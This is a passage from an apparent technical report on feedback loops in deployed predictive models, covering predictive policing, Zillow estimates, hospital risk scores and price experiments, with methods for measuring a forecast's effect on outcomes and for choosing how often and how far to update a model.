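If the two rates are equal, this reduces to y = f. Then b is 1, a is zero, and every split of patrols matches the records it produces. Ensign and colleagues proved that the long-run split is then random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting records. If each region starts with one incident, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely, even though the regions are identical.

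If the rates are 11% in A and 10% in B, the slope of the curve is 1.1 near f = 0 and about 0.91 near f = 1. Repeated refitting therefore moves f away from 0 until it settles at 1. If there is no noise and each refit uses only the newest records, an even split becomes 52% for A after one refit and 91% after 24. Ensign and colleagues proved that the random version, which keeps all its records, also ends up sending the officer to A every time. A police commander would see new incidents in A keep confirming the forecast while records from B dwindle. The feedback is self-fulfilling because the forecast raises recorded crime, even though actual crime never changes.

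*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by the part of the process that a decision changes, such as people's features, their outcomes or the training data. Decisions about where to patrol change the training data, while a loan's interest rate changes the outcome, which is whether the borrower defaults. The remedy depends on which part changes. A police force that knows where it sent patrols can correct for their effect on its records, but a bank cannot reverse a default that its interest rate helped cause.

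Ensign and colleagues also ran the two-region model with data from Oakland, California. For the two regions with the longest records, they started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents and used estimated drug use, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, as the true crime rates. Patrols allocated in proportion to those rates would spend 56.7% of their time in the first region, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all patrols there.

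Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the record no matter where the officer is. When reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the paper's formula gives a long-run share of about 60% for the first region. That is much better than 100%, but still above the correct 56.7%. The formula also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both regions, but Ensign and colleagues point out that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

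Their correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police drop 90% of the incidents that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If f is A's share of patrols and λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates, the expected numbers of incidents left are f(1 − f)λ_A and (1 − f)f λ_B, so their ratio is that of the true crime rates. The forecasting program itself doesn't have to change. Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on PredPol, a program that the Los Angeles police used at the time, in 300 simulated runs of one year each. Without the correction, the forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right shares. With it, they fluctuated around the right shares but were still very noisy. The correction removes only the bias from where patrols go, so the filtered records are still wrong if officers overlook more crime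 in one region than in the other.

### House prices

The US property website Zillow displays an estimated value, called a Zestimate, for each home. Sellers and buyers look at the estimate when they negotiate, and the sale price becomes training data for later estimates. The evidence for this loop comes from real sales, so it is stronger than any available for airlines or police patrols.

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, estimate that raising the value Zillow displays for a home by $10,000 raises its expected sale price by $1,500, so b is about 0.15. They also found that when a home sells for $10,000 more, the estimates for roughly 25 similar homes rise by $2,000 or more. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, likewise found that Zillow's estimates affect listing and selling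 outcomes and respond quickly to listings and sales. Both studies used Zillow's updates to its algorithm, which change a home's estimate even though the home has not changed.

A b of 0.15 is well within the stable range. If every estimate in a town were $10,000 too high and Zillow refitted fully to the resulting sales each time, the error would fall to $1,500 after one refit and $225 after the next. Disturbances in the simulations in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* are also short-lived and eventually die out.

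b depends on how many people use the estimate and how closely they follow it. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, varied both in simulations of a house-price model. If half of all sales involve people who consult the estimate, and they move the price 30% of the way towards it, b is 0.15. If everybody consults it and moves the price 90% of the way, b is 0.9. A service can therefore strengthen its own feedback loop by becoming more popular. The effects may become visible only after the model has been in use for some time, according to the summary of Khritankov's work in *When Predictions Shape Reality*.

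Malik and Manzoor's theoretical model describes how b could rise by itself. Suppose that a home would sell for v if nobody saw an estimate, and that it sells for (1 − b)v + b f when an estimate f is on display. Self-fulfilling feedback then hides part of the error, so at b = 0.15 an estimate that is $10,000 too high appears only $8,500 too high. The website uses recorded errors to calculate the range it displays around each estimate, so the range is too narrow. People rely more on an estimate with a narrower range, which raises b and reduces the recorded errors further. The process ends at b = 1, where sale prices equal the estimates and recorded errors are zero, but neither the prices nor the estimates have any connection to v.

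The field data show that reliance varies with the width of the displayed range, which the argument depends on, but they do not show a market anywhere near that end point. Malik and Manzoor also compare the three months before and after a major update to the algorithm in June 2021. The average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, but the displayed range widened from 22.69% to 24.66%. They suggest that the earlier ranges were too narrow and that Zillow corrected them. Zillow may have changed how it calculates the range for some other reason, however, and Malik and Manzoor say that the episode does not confirm their model.

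### Risk scores that prompt treatment

In medicine, a successful forecast often prevents the event it predicts. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency hospital admission. A risk score correctly includes this effect, and doctors take patients off the drug. The hospital then refits the score using each patient's prescriptions at the time of scoring and later admissions. Many patients recorded as taking the drug did well because they had stopped taking it, so the new score underestimates its danger. If doctors trust the new score, they prescribe the drug again.

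Numbers make the loop easier to follow. Suppose that patients of a certain kind have a 40% risk without extra care, and that each percentage point on the score prompts enough care to remove 0.6 points of risk:

y = 0.4 − 0.6 f

The first score is 40%, and with the care it prompts, 16% of these patients have an emergency admission. The refitted score is 16%, so doctors do less and 30.4% are admitted. The next two scores are 30.4% and 21.8%, and the scores eventually settle at 25%. If each point of score lowered risk by 1.2 points instead, the score would alternate between 40% and zero indefinitely, much as the road forecast did at b = −1.2. Each new version of the model would then switch patients with identical records between high and low risk.

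Liley and colleagues prove that, in their model, repeated refitting either settles on a stable score or ends up alternating between two values. If a higher score always leads to more intervention, each kind of patient has exactly one stable score. When the slope of the refitted score against the current score is −1 or steeper at that point, refitting ends up alternating unless it starts exactly at the stable score. If the response to the score is weak enough, refitting always settles. The proof assumes that each refit estimates the current risk perfectly and uses only the latest data, and that the effects of treatment do not carry over to the next round.

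A settled score can still mislead doctors. In the example, 25% is accurate for patients who receive the care that a score of 25% prompts. A doctor who reads it as the risk without extra care underestimates that risk, which is 40%, and could withhold care as a result. Liley and colleagues also construct a case in which a better-fitting method produces a score that performs worse once doctors act on it. A hospital that compared only recorded performance might reject the better method.

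Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated interventions in real hospital records. They divided intensive-care records from a Boston hospital into ten periods of equal length, trained a model to predict death on one period, and "deployed" it in the next by changing some correctly predicted deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. At the lowest intervention rate they tested, 5% of correct warnings prevented a death. With the model's threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, one retraining raised the share of survivors who triggered a false alarm from 56% to 73% (specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27). Performance then roughly levelled off, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

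A second feature of the simulation may partly explain such a large loss from so few prevented deaths. The researchers also changed 1% of correct all-clears into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglect because of a low score. If one patient in ten dies, 5% of the correct warnings amounts to 45 prevented deaths per 10,000 patients, while the neglect adds about 40 deaths. Deaths among patients who looked safe are especially damaging to specificity, because the model has to raise many more alarms to catch them. The researchers also report large fluctuations from one period to the next.

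The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), used data from 130,000 admissions in New York and Boston and found that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. A new model for predicting death also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was trained on data from a period in which staff were already acting on another model's warnings of kidney injury. Some patients with dangerous readings had survived because those warnings prompted treatment. In the 2022 version, Vaid and colleagues tried marking the patients whose treatment had followed a prediction and tried dropping them from the data. For the retrained model, these remedies repaired one summary measure of performance but not the loss of specificity.

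Medical forecasts can be self-fulfilling as well as self-negating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* contrasts a readmission score, which prompts follow-up care, with a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The readmission score can seem less accurate because the follow-up care works. When a patient who might have lived dies after treatment is withdrawn, the death counts as a correct forecast, so the mortality model can seem accurate partly because of the harm it caused.

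### Price forecasts in the laboratory

In a laboratory market, the experimenter chooses b and so can compare the two signs of feedback with everything else held equal, which none of these cases does. In *Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback*, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) asked groups of six people to forecast a price for 50 periods. The price depended only on the average of the six forecasts and a small random disturbance. A one-unit rise in the average forecast lowered the price by about 0.95 in one kind of market and raised it by about 0.95 in the other. The stable price was 60 in both.

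If every participant had repeated the last price, the distance from 60 would have halved about every 14 periods under both kinds of feedback. Instead, prices soon settled close to 60 under self-negating feedback. Under self-fulfilling feedback, participants quickly came to agree with one another but tended to extrapolate recent trends, and prices made long, slow swings around 60.

The size of the forecast errors helps to explain the difference. An average forecast of 65 misses the price by almost ten units under self-negating feedback but by only a quarter of a unit under self-fulfilling feedback, so participants in the second case have almost no reason to change their forecasts. The experiment gives direct evidence that the sign of feedback affects how human forecasters behave. Its results can't be used to predict how a fixed retraining procedure would behave, because under self-negating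 feedback people learn to hold back, while such a procedure continues to overshoot.

*Can Generative AI Agents Behave Like Humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) used language-model agents to forecast prices in markets modelled on such experiments. When given a memory of three past periods and settings that made their answers vary, the agents reproduced the broad contrast between the two kinds of market, but they differed less from one another than people do.

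### Telling a loop from an ordinary change

Every symptom in these cases can also be explained without feedback. The timing of refits offers a first clue, because swings caused by retraining should follow the release of new versions rather than the calendar. This clue is weak when feedback is self-fulfilling, because the result is a slow drift with no obvious rhythm. Stronger evidence requires a change in the forecast that is unrelated to the outcome, such as the updates that revealed the feedback loop at Zillow.

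| Symptom | Likely sign of b | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for the same kind of case jump up and down with successive versions | Negative | Small training samples, or a season that happens to match the refit schedule |
| A known danger looks harmless after a refit | Negative | Treatment has improved for everyone, or recent patients were less ill |
| False alarms increase after retraining, and the model underestimates risk | Negative | The mix of patients or the way staff record outcomes has changed |
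| Full-fare sales keep falling while planes stay equally full | Positive | Customers have less money, or a competitor has cut its fares |
| Records pile up where the model sends people and dry up elsewhere | Positive, through the records | The problem really is concentrated there |
| Recorded errors shrink, but independent valuations don't confirm the improvement | Positive | Recent cases were easier, or the independent valuations are out of date |
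| Forecasts drift slowly in one direction with small errors throughout | Positive | Demand or prices have a real trend |
| Accuracy rises while one group of users disappears from the data | Unclear, because the loop changes who is in the data | The group left for reasons unrelated to the model |

The last row comes from an example by Pagan and colleagues. Voice assistants are less accurate for non-native speakers, and some of those speakers stop using them. Later versions train mostly on data from native speakers, and average accuracy among the remaining users can rise even if the assistant has become worse for everyone who left.

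## Measuring how strongly the forecast moves the outcome

Symptoms may suggest the sign of b, but an operator deciding whether to keep refitting a model also needs to know the size of b. In the road example, the forecast settles if b is −0.8 and swings ever more widely if b is −1.2. To tell these apart, the operator needs cases where the forecast differed while everything else that affects the outcome stayed the same. Many deployed models never produce such cases, so collecting more records doesn't necessarily help.

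### What an ordinary log leaves open

If the app always displays the same forecast, its log contains no information about what a different one would do. The problem is less obvious when forecasts vary with the weather. Suppose the app forecasts f = 20 + 2x, where x is the rainfall in millimetres, and the average delay matches the forecast in all weathers. Two explanations fit equally well:

y = 20 + 2x

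y = 36 + 3.6x − 0.8f

In the first explanation, drivers ignore the app and b is zero. In the second, b is −0.8, but substituting the app's formula for f turns the equation back into 20 + 2x. Data from this deployment can't distinguish the two, however much we collect, because they give different delays only for forecasts that the app never made. If it displayed 25 minutes on a dry day, the delay would be 20 minutes under the first explanation and 16 under the second.

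If an analyst plotted delays against any stable model's forecasts, the slope would be exactly one, whatever the value of b, because the forecasts match the average outcomes.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves the general result that if the forecast is a fixed function of the features, its effect on the outcome cannot be recovered from the log, even with unlimited data. The paper also calculates the extra error from ignoring this effect. With squared error and a linear response of slope b, a model trained on outcomes from one deployment and tested under another has an extra error of b² times the mean squared difference between the two deployments' forecasts. At b = −0.8, a five-minute change in every forecast adds 16 to the squared error.

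Adding the forecast to the model as an input is a risky remedy. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried this on census records with a simulated response to the forecasts. When the forecast was a fixed linear function of the other inputs, the fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast and predicted the effects of a new deployment less accurately than a model without that input.

### Conditions that make b recoverable

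The same paper gives three conditions under which a log that includes the forecasts does contain enough information.

Random variation in the forecasts requires the fewest assumptions. If the app sometimes adds or subtracts a minute at random, evenings with the same rainfall get different forecasts, and any systematic difference in delay must come from the forecast. The log can then be used to estimate the effect of any forecast the app could have displayed in that weather, but not of those outside that range. Some systems already add random noise to protect privacy. In other settings, random variation is unacceptable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that a lender would have to assign interest rates to applicants at random.

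An analyst can also find b if the model is overparameterised, meaning more complex than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the app's forecast includes a term 0.1x², while the direct effect of rain on delays is linear in x. Any curvature in the delays must then come through the forecast, so if the recorded delays contain a term −0.08x², b is −0.8. But the analyst has to know that the direct effect is linear. If rain itself contributes 0.02x², the recorded term is −0.06x² and the analyst gets −0.6. The method also assumes that the forecast's effect is linear and adds to that of the features.

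Discrete forecasts make the forecast's effect easier to measure because they can jump even when the features barely change. Suppose the app rounds its forecasts to the nearest five minutes. Evenings with unrounded forecasts of 22.4 and 22.6 minutes are nearly identical, yet drivers see 20 on one and 25 on the other. If the average delay drops by four minutes at the 22.5-minute cutoff, b is −4/5, or −0.8. This estimate is valid only if every other influence on delay varies smoothly at the cutoff, and it applies elsewhere only if the forecast's effect doesn't depend on the features.

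In the census simulations, each condition let the fitted model predict the effects of a new deployment about as accurately as a model trained on data from that deployment. Small amounts of noise were enough. However, the simulations were designed to satisfy the assumptions.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that one person's forecast does not affect anyone else's outcome. This assumption clearly fails on a road because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, a driver's travel time depends on what the other drivers were told. If the app showed 25 minutes to one randomly chosen driver and 20 to everyone else, that driver would meet almost the same traffic, and the experiment would estimate b to be near zero. The app therefore has to vary the forecast for all drivers on the road together and compare one rush hour with another.

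### Reading b from two refits

Refitting itself creates some of the missing variation, because successive versions make different forecasts for the same road and weather. Hardt shows that two refits are enough to recover b if nothing else changes. Since each forecast is a + b times the one before, the constant a disappears when one forecast is subtracted from the next, and

b = (second change in the forecast) / (first change in the forecast)

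In the sequence 25, 16, 23.2, the changes are −9 and +7.2, so b is 7.2/−9, or −0.8. The constant a is then 16 + 0.8 × 25, or 36, and the stable point is 36/1.8, or 20 minutes. The operator can deploy 20 without waiting for the swings to fade. The method also works for loops that would never settle. For a model with many forecasts and a common b, Hardt multiplies each forecast's second change by its first, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared first changes. If b differs between roads, the operator can calculate a separate ratio for each.

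The ratio equals b only if each update is a full refit to the latest deployment's data. Under partial updates, the ratio equals the multiplier instead.

Changes unrelated to the forecast can make the ratio badly misleading. Suppose roadworks add three minutes to a during the second deployment. The third forecast is then 26.2 instead of 23.2, the changes are −9 and +10.2, and the ratio is −1.13. The operator would conclude that a stable loop was unstable. Hardt notes that when the environment varies over time, ratios of successive changes isolate the feedback only under further restrictions on how the environment varies.

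Sampling noise causes a similar problem. If each refit has an independent error with a standard deviation of two minutes, the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of about 2.8 minutes. Dividing this by the first change of nine minutes gives an uncertainty of roughly 0.3 in the ratio, so a true value of −0.8 could easily appear as −0.5 or −1.1. If the first change had been one minute, the uncertainty would have been about 2.8, too large for the ratio to be useful.

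Averaging over many refits doesn't solve this once the forecast is only fluctuating around its stable point. A forecast that happens to be high is usually followed by a lower one, even if there is no feedback. With the noisy recursion for the road, the pooled ratio approaches −(1 − b)/2. That is −0.5 when b is zero and −0.1 when b is 0.8, so even strong self-fulfilling feedback would appear slightly self-negating. Comparing the forecasts rather than their changes removes this bias if a is constant, but a slow trend in traffic then looks like self-fulfilling feedback. The two-step method is therefore most useful just after a large, known change in the model, when little else is changing.

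### Varying the forecast on purpose

A more dependable approach is to add a small random number, u, to each published forecast. Because u is unrelated to the weather, roadworks or anything else, any relation between u and the later delay must come from the forecast. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed this method to measure how a model's forecast affects its own next forecast. With the outcome in place of the next forecast, the estimate is

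b ≈ Cov(y, u) / Var(u)

and its standard error is approximately

σ / (σ_u √n)

Here n is the number of published forecasts, σ_u is the standard deviation of the added noise, and σ is the standard deviation of the part of the delay that the original forecast doesn't explain.

Suppose σ is six minutes and σ_u is one minute. The standard error is then 0.2 with 900 forecasts and 0.1 with 3,600. A single road with ten rush hours a week would take about seven years to produce 3,600 forecasts. Increasing σ_u to three minutes reduces the number needed for a standard error of 0.1 to 400, or about nine months, but makes the app less accurate because the noise adds (1 − b)²σ_u² to the squared error. At b = −0.8, this adds about 3 when σ_u is one minute and 29 when it is three, compared with a natural variance of 36. The operator could instead pool a thousand roads and finish in two days, provided that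 b is similar on all of them and the roads don't affect one another.

The sample size is the number of separately varied forecasts, not the number of trips. Ten thousand drivers who see the same altered forecast provide only one observation of its effect. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives an example from Google's advertising data of what happens when analysts choose the wrong unit. Treating every click as independent gave standard errors that were much too small, and even treating every search query as independent understated them by about 10%, because one user can make several queries.

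Wager and colleagues tested their method on historical data from a search engine's classifier, after adding feedback with half a dozen artificial rules. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, including a jump at a point where they had set it to look for one. This pilot shows that the method can work even when the feedback does not follow its assumed form, but the researchers did not measure any feedback from the real classifier.

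The best size for the random changes also depends on whether the response is linear. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, estimate the slope of the retraining map by deploying copies of the model, each with one parameter shifted slightly. If the shift is too small, sampling noise hides its effect, and if it is too large, the method measures an average slope over a wide range, which may differ from the slope at the current model. The method needs an extra deployment for every parameter in each round, so it suits a model with few parameters much better than a large one.

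Gao and colleagues also derive error bands for the retrained model, which must include errors carried over from earlier rounds as well as the sampling error of the latest refit. In their simulated lending market, leaving out the earlier errors made almost no difference when feedback was mild but made the bands too narrow when it was stronger. On the road at b = −0.9, the long-run variance of the forecast is 5.3 times the variance from one refit, so a band based only on the latest refit would be less than half as wide as it should be.

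### When the effect is too small to detect

For yes-or-no outcomes, an operator can assign high and low forecasts at random and compare the results. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many cases this requires. If the outcome occurs in a share p of one group and q of the other, the number needed in each group at the usual 5% significance level is

N = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²]

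If a high-risk label lowers emergency admissions from 20% to 16%, N is about 710 patients. If it lowers them only to 19%, N is about 12,000. With N patients, the test has only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect, because the formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the cutoff for significance. An 80% chance requires roughly twice as many patients.

Gower-Winter and Krempl applied the test to records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the forecast and a click as the outcome. When run on all the records, the test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000 records.

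The test compares averages, so it could miss a label that helps some people and harms others equally. It also requires the operator to give some people forecasts that are probably wrong. In a hospital, that could mean withholding care from high-risk patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that deploying a model may be inappropriate if the effect is too subtle to detect with an acceptable number of such cases and no other method is available.

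### A stability margin for simulated bond dealers

Operators could avoid some of this experimentation if they could calculate the multiplier from quantities they already record. *REFLEX* (Nagarajan and Ashok, 2026) attempts this for corporate bonds. Clients trade these bonds through dealers, who quote one price for buying and another for selling. The gap between the two prices is called the spread, and half of it is the half-spread. A narrower spread attracts more ordinary clients, but also more informed ones, who trade just before the price moves against the dealer.

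In the simulated market, a dealer sets a spread, records the trades it attracts, and refits the model. The model includes the effect of the spread on ordinary trade but treats informed trade as fixed at its latest level. This produces self-negating feedback. A narrow spread attracts a lot of informed trade, and because the model holds that volume constant, refitting gives a wider spread to charge more for it. The wider spread drives much of the informed trade away, so the next refit gives a narrower one.

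Nagarajan and Ashok calculate the multiplier with local versions of the constants from Perdomo and colleagues' theorem:

1. Widening the spread by one unit reduces informed trade by ε.
2. Each unit of informed trade lost lowers the slope of expected profit, as a function of the spread, by β.
3. The most profitable spread is where that slope is zero. The curvature of expected profit there is γ, so when the slope falls by εβ, the best spread narrows by εβ/γ.

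The multiplier is therefore −εβ/γ, and the loop settles locally if the multiplier's size, m, is below one. If the market model is right, m is the actual size of the multiplier at one particular spread, whereas the theorem's ratio is a worst case. The stability margin, or headroom, is γ/β, the value ε would have to reach to make the loop unstable.

To check the formula, Nagarajan and Ashok ran pairs of deployments, one with a spread slightly wider than the current one and one with a spread slightly narrower. They refitted the dealer's model on each deployment and divided the difference between the two recommended spreads by the difference between the two deployed ones. Both deployments in a pair used the same random numbers, so most of the noise cancelled. A real dealer can't repeat the same trading day with a different spread and would have to compare similar bonds or periods instead, with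 much more noise.

Repeated estimates of ε give an average and an error band. The verdict is "stable" if the whole band lies below the headroom, "unstable" if the whole band lies above it, and "undecided" otherwise. The "undecided" verdict keeps a dealer from assuming that retraining is safe when the evidence is inconclusive.

The researchers then increased the gain, which controls how strongly informed trade responds to the spread. At a gain of 2, where the loop settles, the formula predicted an m of 0.426, and the median measurement was 8% lower, at 0.390. The loop becomes unstable when m exceeds 1. The formula predicted that this would happen at a gain of 4.70, but the measured m passed 1 at about 3.17. At a gain of 4, a dealer relying on the formula would have kept refitting in a market that was unstable according to the paired test.

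The formula's predicted threshold was too high because it used the market's liquidity from before the dealer's quotes had changed it. In the simulator, trading makes the market more liquid, and greater liquidity brings more informed trade at any given spread. The paper's liquidity measure rose from the assumed value of 1 to about 2.3. When Nagarajan and Ashok put this value into the formula, the predicted threshold fell to between 2.8 and 3.0, slightly below the measured one. But a dealer can observe the higher liquidity only after deploying, so the corrected margin can't be calculated entirely in advance.

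Different ways of estimating ε also gave very different answers. These are the results at a gain of 5, beyond the threshold:

| Method | Estimate of ε |
|---|---|
| Paired deployments, working backwards from m | 0.508 |
| Formula with the assumed liquidity | 0.764 |
| Formula with the realised liquidity | 1.726 |
| Curve fitted to informed trade at different spreads | 4.011 |
| Earth mover's distance between the trades at two spreads | 4.578 |

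The largest estimate is nine times the smallest. Some of this spread is expected, because the methods do not measure quite the same thing. The earth mover's distance captures any change in the distribution of trades, so it is an upper limit on the change in the average. The fitted curve includes some of the liquidity effect that the formula leaves out. The paired estimate depends on a measurement of m that becomes erratic beyond the threshold. At a gain of 8, eight runs gave values from 0.03 to 2.05. Even so, m is proportional to ε, so a dealer who combined these estimates of ε with the same β and γ would get values of m that also differed ninefold. A new estimate is therefore comparable only with earlier ones from the same method.

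The instability also depends on where the test starts. At the stable spread, the predicted m levelled off at 0.61 as the gain rose, because wide spreads attract little informed trade. The thresholds above apply to refits that start from the spread in use during the test. The simulator also covers slower updating, competing dealers and training that corrects for the dealer's influence.

Nagarajan and Ashok then calculated the headroom from public market data for 1990 to 2026. From calm to crisis periods, it fell by a factor of about 4.4 for investment-grade bonds and 4.3 for riskier high-yield bonds. But dealers also widened their spreads in crises, which lowered m at the observed spreads, from 0.85 to 0.14 for investment-grade bonds. The smaller headroom therefore did not bring these markets closer to instability.

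These figures show that the index can be computed from real data, but they do not validate it, and the paper says so. The data contain no individual dealers' trades or inventories, and the researchers set the scale of informed trade from published ratios instead of estimating it. The crisis estimates come from only 74 days, and the fit implies, implausibly, that ordinary customers did not respond to the spread at all. Validating the index would require records of dealers' refits and the trades that followed.

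### Detecting model-caused drift in a live stream

A model can also change which cases arrive, as when a recommendation brings in more viewers of the same kind. The road's b doesn't measure this drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a test called CheckerBoard to distinguish it from drift with outside causes.

The test divides the range of one feature into strips and gives the cases in neighbouring strips opposite labels, 0 and 1, regardless of what the model would predict. After a fixed number of cases, 1,000 by default, it swaps the labels. If correct predictions attract more cases of the same kind, the cases in a strip should become more common while its label is correct, but not while it is wrong. The test compares the first and last 100 cases in each period to check whether growth differs between correct and incorrect labels. Most outside changes do not follow the schedule of label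 swaps, so they are unlikely to produce the same pattern.

In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the test detected feedback when the periods were long enough, unless the feedback was weak. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20% across the experiments, although the significance threshold was 1%, so a single alarm is weak evidence of feedback. Sudden outside changes had little effect on the test unless they happened more often than the labels swapped. A gradual movement of cases from one strip to the next could mislead the test if it coincided with a swap.

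For comparison, the researchers paired two standard detectors with a simple classifier whose predictions caused drift. ADWIN, which monitors the incoming data for changes, detected the drift more reliably than CheckerBoard at all but the weakest setting, but it reacts in the same way to changes that the predictions did not cause. DDM, which monitors the classifier's error rate for increases, missed the drift every time because the feedback did not raise that rate.

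CheckerBoard worked less well when the deployed model handled some of the cases, and there is little new drift to find once a model has reached a stable state. It also failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Because it uses deliberately wrong predictions, it is easier to justify for video recommendations than for medical warnings. The researchers simulated all the feedback in these experiments because they knew of no real dataset with confirmed model-caused drift.

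### An order of work

For an operator who can vary the forecast safely, these methods suggest the following sequence:

1. Log every published forecast, with the model version, the inputs, the forecast before any random change, the change itself and the eventual outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that benchmark datasets rarely include the predictions people received, and an analyst usually can't reconstruct them later.
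2. Vary the forecast slightly at random, for the whole group that shares an outcome. On a road, that means one change per rush hour, not one per driver. Choose the size of the changes by weighing the extra forecast error against the time needed for a useful estimate. Where random changes are unacceptable, rounding cutoffs or past updates to the algorithm may serve instead, but they require stronger assumptions.
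3. Estimate b with an error band, and compare the whole band with the limits of −1 and 1 for full refits. If the estimate for the road is −0.8, the 95% band after 900 forecasts runs from −1.19 to −0.41, so the verdict is "undecided". After 3,600 forecasts it runs from just above −1.00 to −0.60, which is only just "stable".
4. Repeat the estimate when the number of users, the way they see the forecast or the state of the market changes. The bond simulation shows why this matters even straight after a launch: the deployment itself can change the conditions behind the first estimate.

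## Choosing how often and how far to update the model

An operator with an estimate of b still has to decide how long to wait between updates and how far each update should move the model towards the best fit. Retraining less often stabilises the feedback loop only in some circumstances, and it can make a stable loop unstable when people respond slowly.

### Longer gaps between full refits

Suppose drivers respond to a new forecast at once. If the app shows 25 minutes and b is −1.2, the delay averages 14 minutes on the first day and still averages 14 on the thirtieth. A full refit gives the same next forecast after a day as after a month, so the multiplier stays at b. The gap between refits changes only how long each swing takes. At b = −1.2 an error doubles in about four refits, which takes four days with daily refits and four months with monthly ones. Longer gaps give the operator time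 to notice the problem but do not remove it.

Longer deployments do reduce noise. If each refit uses the average of a ten-day deployment instead of a single day, and the days vary independently, the random error in each refit has a tenth of the variance. The loop still amplifies this noise by the same factor, so at b = −0.9 the long-run variance of the forecast also falls to a tenth, from 5.3 times the daily variance to 0.53 times.

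This creates a trade-off when data are scarce, because splitting a fixed number of observations among more refits makes each refit noisier. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study this trade-off for forecasts that come with a range meant to contain the outcome with a set probability. They show that reaching a given accuracy at the stable point can take about four times as much data at a feedback strength of 0.5 as without feedback, and about 100 times as much at 0.9. Their worst case is a self-fulfilling forecast, because an error of δ in a moves the stable point by δ/(1 − b), which is 10δ at b = 0.9 but only about half of δ at b = −0.9.

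Their more efficient method refits until the effect of the starting model has faded, averages the next several models, and deploys the average. In the road example, this works far better when b is negative. At b = −0.9, the average of ten successive forecasts has a variance of about 0.04s², compared with 5.3s² for the last forecast alone, because high and low forecasts alternate and largely cancel. At b = 0.9, the average has a variance of 3.8s², because successive forecasts tend to err in the same direction.

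### Moving part of the way

A partial update moves the forecast a fraction h of the way to the best fit:

f(next) = f + h (a + b f − f)

Subtracting the stable point gives

f(next) − f* = [1 − h(1 − b)] (f − f*)

The multiplier is now 1 − h(1 − b). The loop settles if b is below 1 and h is below 2/(1 − b).

On a road with b = −3 and a = 80, the stable point is again 20 minutes. A forecast of 25 minutes leads to a delay of 5 minutes. A full refit would lower the forecast to 5, the next delay would be 65 minutes, and the swings would keep growing. The recorded error is (1 − b) times the forecast's distance from the stable point, so a forecast that is 5 minutes off produces an error of 20 minutes. Moving the forecast a quarter of the way toward the recorded delay takes it from 25 to 20. Moving it half of the way takes it to 15, and the next update takes it back to 25, so h must be below 0.5.

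Partial updates help even when the operator has only a rough estimate of b. The loop settles for any b between 1 − 2/h and 1, a range that runs from −3 to 1 when h = 0.5 and from −7 to 1 when h = 0.25. In the measurement example, 900 varied forecasts placed b between −1.19 and −0.41, too wide a range to show whether full refits were safe. Half updates are safe across that whole range, with a multiplier between about −0.10 and 0.30, so an operator who adopts them can postpone the much longer experiment.

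Partial updates also suppress noise. If the best fit has an independent random error with variance s², the long-run variance of the forecast is

v = h s² / [(1 − b)(2 − h(1 − b))]

At b = −0.9, replacing full refits with half updates lowers v from 5.3s² to 0.25s². It also reduces the size of the multiplier from 0.9 to 0.05, so the model converges faster.

When b is between 0 and 1, partial updates correct errors more slowly than full refits. At b = 0.8, full refits shrink an error to a tenth of its original size in 11 updates, while quarter updates take 45. The fastest choice would be h = 1/(1 − b), or 5, which moves the forecast far beyond the best fit. That is dangerous if the estimate of b is wrong. If b is really 0.5, the multiplier, 1 + h(b − 1), becomes −1.5, and the error grows with each update. When b is above 1, no positive h works because the multiplier is always above 1. At b =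 1.2, quarter updates lower it from 1.2 to 1.05, so the forecast still drifts away, but more slowly.

An app that covers many roads can use a different h for each. A single value would have to suit the road with the most negative b, so errors would shrink very slowly on roads where forecasts are self-fulfilling.

### Gradient steps in larger models

In a model with many parameters, the usual partial update is a gradient step, which moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss on the current data. In the road example, where the loss is half the squared error, the step size equals h.

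In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) prove that repeated gradient steps of a suitable size reach the stable point if the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below one and the stable point is not at the edge of the permitted parameter range. They also prove that if ρ is one or more, gradient steps can fail whatever positive step sizes the operator chooses.

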